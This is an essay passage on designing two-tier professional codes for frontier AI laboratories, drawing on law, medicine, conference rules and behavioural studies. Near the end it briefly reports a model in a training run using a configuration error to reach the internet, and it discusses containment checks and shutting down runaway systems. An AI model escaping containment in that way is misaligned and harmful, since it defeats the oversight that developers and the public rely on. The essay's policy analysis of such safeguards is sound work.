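Radio was an unusually easy precaution to assess because a set cost little, the government broadcast forecasts twice a day, and both captains admitted that they would probably have taken shelter if they had heard them. Few AI precautions have such good evidence behind them. A profession should therefore be ready to require a precaution before it becomes customary, but only when there is good reason to think it works and the burden is reasonable for the danger. A laboratory safeguard that depends on one conscientious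 engineer's private script is like the captains' privately owned radios. An employer that needs the safeguard should supply it and check that it works.

### Do pioneers raise the standard for everyone?

Hand let one company's precaution count against its competitors. The philosopher Vanessa Carbonell thinks that something similar happens in morality. Carbonell (2012), in *The Ratcheting-Up Effect*, argues that people who make great sacrifices increase what everyone else is obliged to do. One of her examples is Paul Farmer, a doctor who founded clinics for some of the world's poorest people, gave them his whole salary and sometimes hiked for hours to see a patient. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

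1. People are obliged to do what others can reasonably demand of them.
2. Nobody can reasonably demand an act from someone who reasonably believes that it would be too great a sacrifice.
3. Learning about people like Farmer can change what it is reasonable to believe about a sacrifice.
4. So learning about them can create an obligation, by removing a belief that would have stood in its way.

A pioneer's example creates an obligation smaller than the pioneer's own sacrifice. A woman who gives $100 a year to charity learns from Farmer, who lived in a hut, that a person can give up far more than she has and still lead a full life. She does not have to live in a hut herself, but she can no longer reasonably believe that giving a few hundred dollars more would be unbearable. Carbonell also considers a slower mechanism, in which Farmer influences doctors much like himself, who influence others,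 until the effect reaches the ordinary donor. Carbonell prefers the direct version because the donor already knows what $500 can buy and would learn little from someone who gives that much.

The second premise is the most controversial. Critics may say that ignorance excuses people from blame without changing what they ought to do. Carbonell replies that parents in 1650 who smoked near their children had no duty to stop, because they could not have known it was harmful. She adds that even if her critics are right, pioneers would still increase what people can be blamed for. That weaker claim is enough for a professional code, which is largely concerned with what members may be sanctioned for.

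The argument applies well to laboratories. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra and soon released a stronger model, so other large laboratories now have less reason to believe that cancelling a release would leave them unable to compete. The argument should also work in reverse. If a careful laboratory delayed a model and went bankrupt, others would have more reason to think the sacrifice was too great.

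Carbonell makes a claim about what people owe, but she does not claim to have shown that they will do more. Kant feared that children raised on stories of noble deeds would become dreamers who thought themselves above everyday duties. Carbonell doubts this, because admiring great goodness could just as well make people more attentive to small duties. Still, a researcher who dreams of saving humanity may find it tedious to check the network settings.

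The effect may also punish pioneers in practice. If every generous act later becomes an obligation, a laboratory's lawyers may advise it never to be generous. They would be right if the new standard bound only the pioneer. California's SB 53 has this weakness, because a company must obey its own published framework, and one that promises more exposes itself to more fines. In the tug case, the new standard bound everyone, so the company that had already supplied radios lost nothing and its slower competitors had to catch up. A profession can avoid the problem by giving the pioneer credit at first, and later requiring the precaution of everyone in a similar position or of nobody.

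### The impact statements of 2020

In 2020 the NeurIPS conference tested a demanding norm on thousands of researchers, which few AI bodies have done. It required each paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering ethical questions and possible consequences for society. Authors who thought the requirement did not apply to their work could say so. The organisers reported that about 9 per cent of submissions lacked a statement and that the statements averaged 168 words. Thirteen technically strong papers went to ethics reviewers, and the organisers rejected four on ethical grounds.

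In 2021 the conference replaced the compulsory statement with a question about harmful effects in a broader checklist. Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues gathered the statements from all the accepted papers and published an analysis in 2022. They concluded that such a requirement needs the right incentives, clear guidance and open discussion of the results.

The 2020 rule combined a minimum standard with an aspirational one. Authors had to write something, which was easy to check, but hardly anyone was penalized for writing something useless. The high rate of compliance shows that researchers will do a small, clearly defined task if publication depends on it, but not that they thought harder about harm or changed their plans. Every author faced the same rule, so there was no comparison group that could reveal such a change. Authors also write the statement after they have finished the research.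 A rule that required them to check an experiment's containment before it starts would have a better chance of preventing harm.

### Fifty hours of free legal work

A draft of the American Bar Association's model rules, circulated around 1980, would have required lawyers to do unpaid work for the public good, but lawyers objected and the drafters dropped the requirement. Under the model rule in place since 1993, a lawyer "should aspire" to give at least 50 hours of unpaid work a year, mainly to people who can't afford to pay. According to a comment on the rule, disciplinary bodies are not meant to enforce it.

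Many lawyers do not reach the 50-hour target. The association surveyed more than 47,000 lawyers in 24 states about the free work they did in 2016. They reported an average of 36.9 hours, and about half had done none. The survey probably overstates how much free work lawyers do, because those who do it have more reason to respond. If every lawyer were required to give 50 hours and did so, the total would rise by at least 36 per cent, even if the most generous lawyers cut back to 50.

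Whether clients would be better off is less certain. In 1992 New Jersey's Supreme Court upheld a system in which judges assign unpaid cases to lawyers in turn, so a mergers specialist may have to defend someone in criminal court. A reluctant lawyer working outside her field may do the work badly. Similarly, a capability researcher forced to spend a month on safety may choose whatever looks respectable and takes the least effort.

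Other American schemes require less. In Florida, giving 20 hours or a sum of money is voluntary, but lawyers must report what they gave, even if it was nothing. New York requires 50 hours of supervised work before a new lawyer can join its bar. Advocates hoped that such early experience would create a habit, but Robert Granfield's 2007 study of law graduates found that compulsory free work at law school did not lead to significantly more free work later.

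Florida's design is the most useful one for AI. A laboratory that must publish its safety spending can still spend little, but it can't pretend to spend more than it does. The public could trust the figures only if there were a common definition of safety spending and auditors to check them.

### Doctors in epidemics

Medicine once required heroism as a minimum. In its first code of ethics, in 1847, the American Medical Association told doctors that during an epidemic they had a duty to face the danger and keep treating the sick, "even at the jeopardy of their own lives". Revised codes later gave doctors more freedom to choose their patients, and the duty to face epidemics disappeared in the second half of the twentieth century, after vaccines and antibiotics had made it seem outdated.

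The question of whether doctors must accept personal risk arose again in the 1980s, when some refused to treat patients with HIV. In 1987 the American Medical Association's ethics council ruled that doctors may not refuse patients they are competent to treat solely because those patients have HIV. In 2004, after the attacks of September 2001 and the SARS epidemic, the association stated that doctors must provide urgent care in disasters even at greater than usual risk to themselves. It added that they should weigh the immediate benefit to patients against the risk of being unable to care for others later.

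The duty changed in content as well as in strength. The modern code is better because it calls for judgement about risk, whereas the 1847 code simply demanded courage. During the 2003 SARS epidemic, health workers made up about a fifth of known cases worldwide and more than two-fifths of those in Canada. A hospital that gives its nurses no masks and then accuses them of cowardice has already neglected its own duty. Likewise, an AI laboratory that wants employees to report dangers owes them a safe way to do so.

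It is hard to tell how much the written duty affects behaviour. In a national survey that Caleb Alexander and Matthew Wynia published in 2003, 80 per cent of American doctors said they would go on treating patients during an outbreak of an unknown and possibly deadly disease. Only 55 per cent thought doctors had an obligation to treat patients in an epidemic if doing so endangered their own health. Many doctors therefore expected to treat patients even though they did not regard it as their duty, but some might not do so in a real outbreak.

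Most worryingly, the duty faded in quiet years, and the profession had to argue about it again in a crisis. AI researchers can settle before an emergency what they would owe in one, such as who must stay to shut down a runaway system.

### Can a rule weaken good motives?

Opponents of demanding rules often cite an experiment in Israeli day-care centres. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, who published it in 2000 as *A Fine Is a Price*, observed ten centres in Haifa for 20 weeks. When parents collected their children late, a teacher had to stay behind. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, less than $3, for arriving more than ten minutes late. The other four changed nothing. Late arrivals at the six centres roughly doubled and stayed at the higher level after the centres abolished the fine in the seventeenth week.

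Gneezy and Rustichini suggested that the parents had treated lateness as an imposition on the teacher and now treated it as a service they could buy. The experiment had a comparison group, which makes the result hard to dismiss, but ten centres in one city are a small sample. Later studies of other fines had mixed results. Tor Helge Holmås and colleagues found in 2010 that elderly Norwegians stayed in hospital longer where local authorities faced fines for failing to take them into care, but Michael Haselhuhn and colleagues found in 2012 that customers who had paid a late fee at a video shop returned their next films more promptly. In a review of 50 experiments published the same year, Samuel Bowles and Sandra Polanía-Reyes concluded that incentives can either weaken or strengthen people's concern for others, depending on the message the incentive conveys.

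This evidence counts more against small fines than against minimum standards. In the race between the two laboratories, A gained $2 billion by releasing early. A fine of $1 million, the most that California can impose for one violation, would take away 0.05 per cent of that gain, and managers could easily treat it as a fee for releasing early. A sanction works better if it removes the profit or makes clear that the conduct was wrong, for example by barring the laboratory from releasing the model.

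The other psychological worry is moral licensing, in which people who have done something good feel entitled to behave worse afterwards. In a study published in 2009, Sonya Sachdeva and colleagues asked 46 students to write about themselves using flattering, neutral or unflattering words, and then invited them to pledge money to charity. Students who had used flattering words pledged $1.07 on average, those who had used neutral words $2.71, and those who had used unflattering words $5.30. A laboratory that congratulates itself on its ideals might relax its ordinary checks in the same way.

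The finding has not held up well. In 2014, Irene Blanken and colleagues reported three failed attempts to replicate studies by Sachdeva's group. A year later, Blanken and two colleagues combined 91 studies of moral licensing and found a fairly small average effect of about 0.3 standard deviations. But journals prefer to publish positive results, and when Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott corrected for this in 2019, one statistical method reduced the effect to about 0.18 and another to roughly zero. Fritts and Miller rely partly on this kind of research in their case against supererogation, so that part of their argument is weaker than it once seemed. The evidence doesn't justify removing ideals from a code, but a profession can still refuse to accept a member's good works as a defence against a charge of negligence.

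### A third of the budget

In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 23 other researchers published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* in *Science*. They called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. They thought safety research was lagging far behind and that spending on it should be comparable to that on capabilities.

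The proposal has had little direct effect. The AI laws of California, New York and the European Union set no such share, and frontier laboratories don't publish accounts that would show whether they meet it. OpenAI came closest when it promised its Superalignment team 20 per cent of the company's existing computing power, but it did not deliver this.

The figure would be easy to state as a minimum standard but hard to enforce fairly. For example, a laboratory spending $10 billion a year on AI research, including $500 million on safety, could meet the target in several ways.

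| Response | Safety | Other AI research | Safety share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | $0.50 billion | $9.50 billion | 5% |
| Spend more on safety | $4.75 billion | $9.50 billion | 33% |
| Cut everything else | $0.50 billion | $1.00 billion | 33% |
| Relabel existing projects | $3.33 billion | $6.67 billion | 33% |

Companies could relabel existing work as safety work at no cost and without reducing any risk. A company could count work that makes its product more reliable, which may do more for performance than for safety. An honest laboratory that defined safety work narrowly would look worse than a dishonest one that defined it broadly, and a panel could take months to tell them apart. If spending rose quickly, there might also be too few people able to supervise the work.

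The proposal is better as an aspirational standard. It gives funders and employees a rough idea of how much a laboratory would spend if it took the problem seriously, and they could expect one that spends 3 per cent to explain why. The exact fraction matters less than what the money buys, and no research has shown that a third is right and a quarter is too little. If laboratories had to report their spending using a common definition, as Florida's lawyers report their pro bono hours, outsiders could at least see which laboratories were making an effort.

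### Safety cases before training

In September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national rules that would require developers to make a safety case before a large training run. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular conditions. The developer must make the argument, so nobody else has to prove that the system is dangerous.

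Other industries have long used safety cases. Britain made them compulsory for offshore oil and gas installations after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Operators must identify what could cause a major accident and show how they will control it.

A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft with a recently completed safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger that caused the fire. The people who prepared it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for more than 30 years. Laboratories would be tempted to make the same assumption about their own systems, especially if they chose and paid their own reviewers.

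Compulsory safety cases nevertheless suit a minimum standard much better than a fixed budget does. The stakes are large, and the rule would apply to every developer above a certain size, so none would gain by ignoring it. It is easy to check whether a laboratory has submitted a case. Its quality is harder to judge, but reviewers can identify plain failures, such as a claim that agents cannot reach the internet when nobody has tested the barrier. People with different ideas of perfect safety can agree that these are errors, just as they can agree on the clearly unacceptable designs that Whitbeck describes.

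A safety case written before training can show how the laboratory will contain the model during training, what it will monitor and what result would make it stop training. It can't show that the finished model will be harmless, because nobody knows exactly in advance what a model will be able to do. The laboratory would then need a further case for release. The first case should cover events like the one in OpenAI's September training run, when a model used a configuration error to reach the internet.

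OpenAI has an interest in the proposal because a rule for everyone would spare it the "competitive cost" it complained of after its pause, and a costly procedure might keep smaller rivals out. The first motive is harmless, since the rule is partly meant to remove the advantage of carelessness. Lawmakers can deal with the second by applying the rule only to training runs large enough to be dangerous. They should also let an independent body judge the cases and give it the power to say no. Without that power, the requirement could produce little more than a much longer version of the 168-word statement.

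### A code with two tiers

A professional code can contain both the minimum and the ideal, as the American Psychological Association's has since 1992. Its general principles describe the profession's highest ideals, and its ethical standards are enforceable rules. The sketch below shows how a code for frontier AI might divide three kinds of work.

| Work | Minimum standard | Aspirational standard |
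|---|---|---|
| Dangerous experiments | Have someone independent check the containment before each run | Help other laboratories to improve theirs |
| Evaluation | Report results honestly and state the limits of the test | Devise tests for dangers that nobody can yet measure |
| Spending | Publish safety spending on a common definition | Spend a third of the research budget on safety |

In 1969 the American Bar Association adopted a code that separated aspirational "ethical considerations" from mandatory "disciplinary rules". Lawyers found it hard to use because courts sometimes relied on the aspirational part when judging them, which left them unsure which statements were binding. The association abandoned the format in 1983. An AI code should therefore put the tiers in separate documents or label each item with its tier, and disciplinary panels should enforce only the minimum.

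Another risk is that companies will endorse the upper tier's ideals in their advertising and do nothing about them. The profession could reduce this risk by letting members choose which aspirations to adopt and requiring them to report each year what they did to pursue them. Lying in the report would then breach the minimum standard of honesty, but achieving little would not.

The line between the tiers should move as researchers learn more, and Whitbeck warns that it has been hard to revise engineering codes fast enough to keep up with technology. A committee could review the upper tier every year and ask whether several laboratories have done each item, how burdensome it was, whether it reduced the danger and whether an outsider can check compliance. An item that passes would become compulsory for every laboratory after a notice period. Independent checks on containment would probably pass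 already. The committee should also be able to demote requirements that turn out to be useless. The field changes quickly, so in an emergency the committee might have to act within days.

The committee should include people from outside the industry. Members who know the technology best also know how each rule would burden them, and the tug owners might well have voted against radios. Outsiders would need to see enough to understand the evidence, which is another reason for laboratories to give independent evaluators access.
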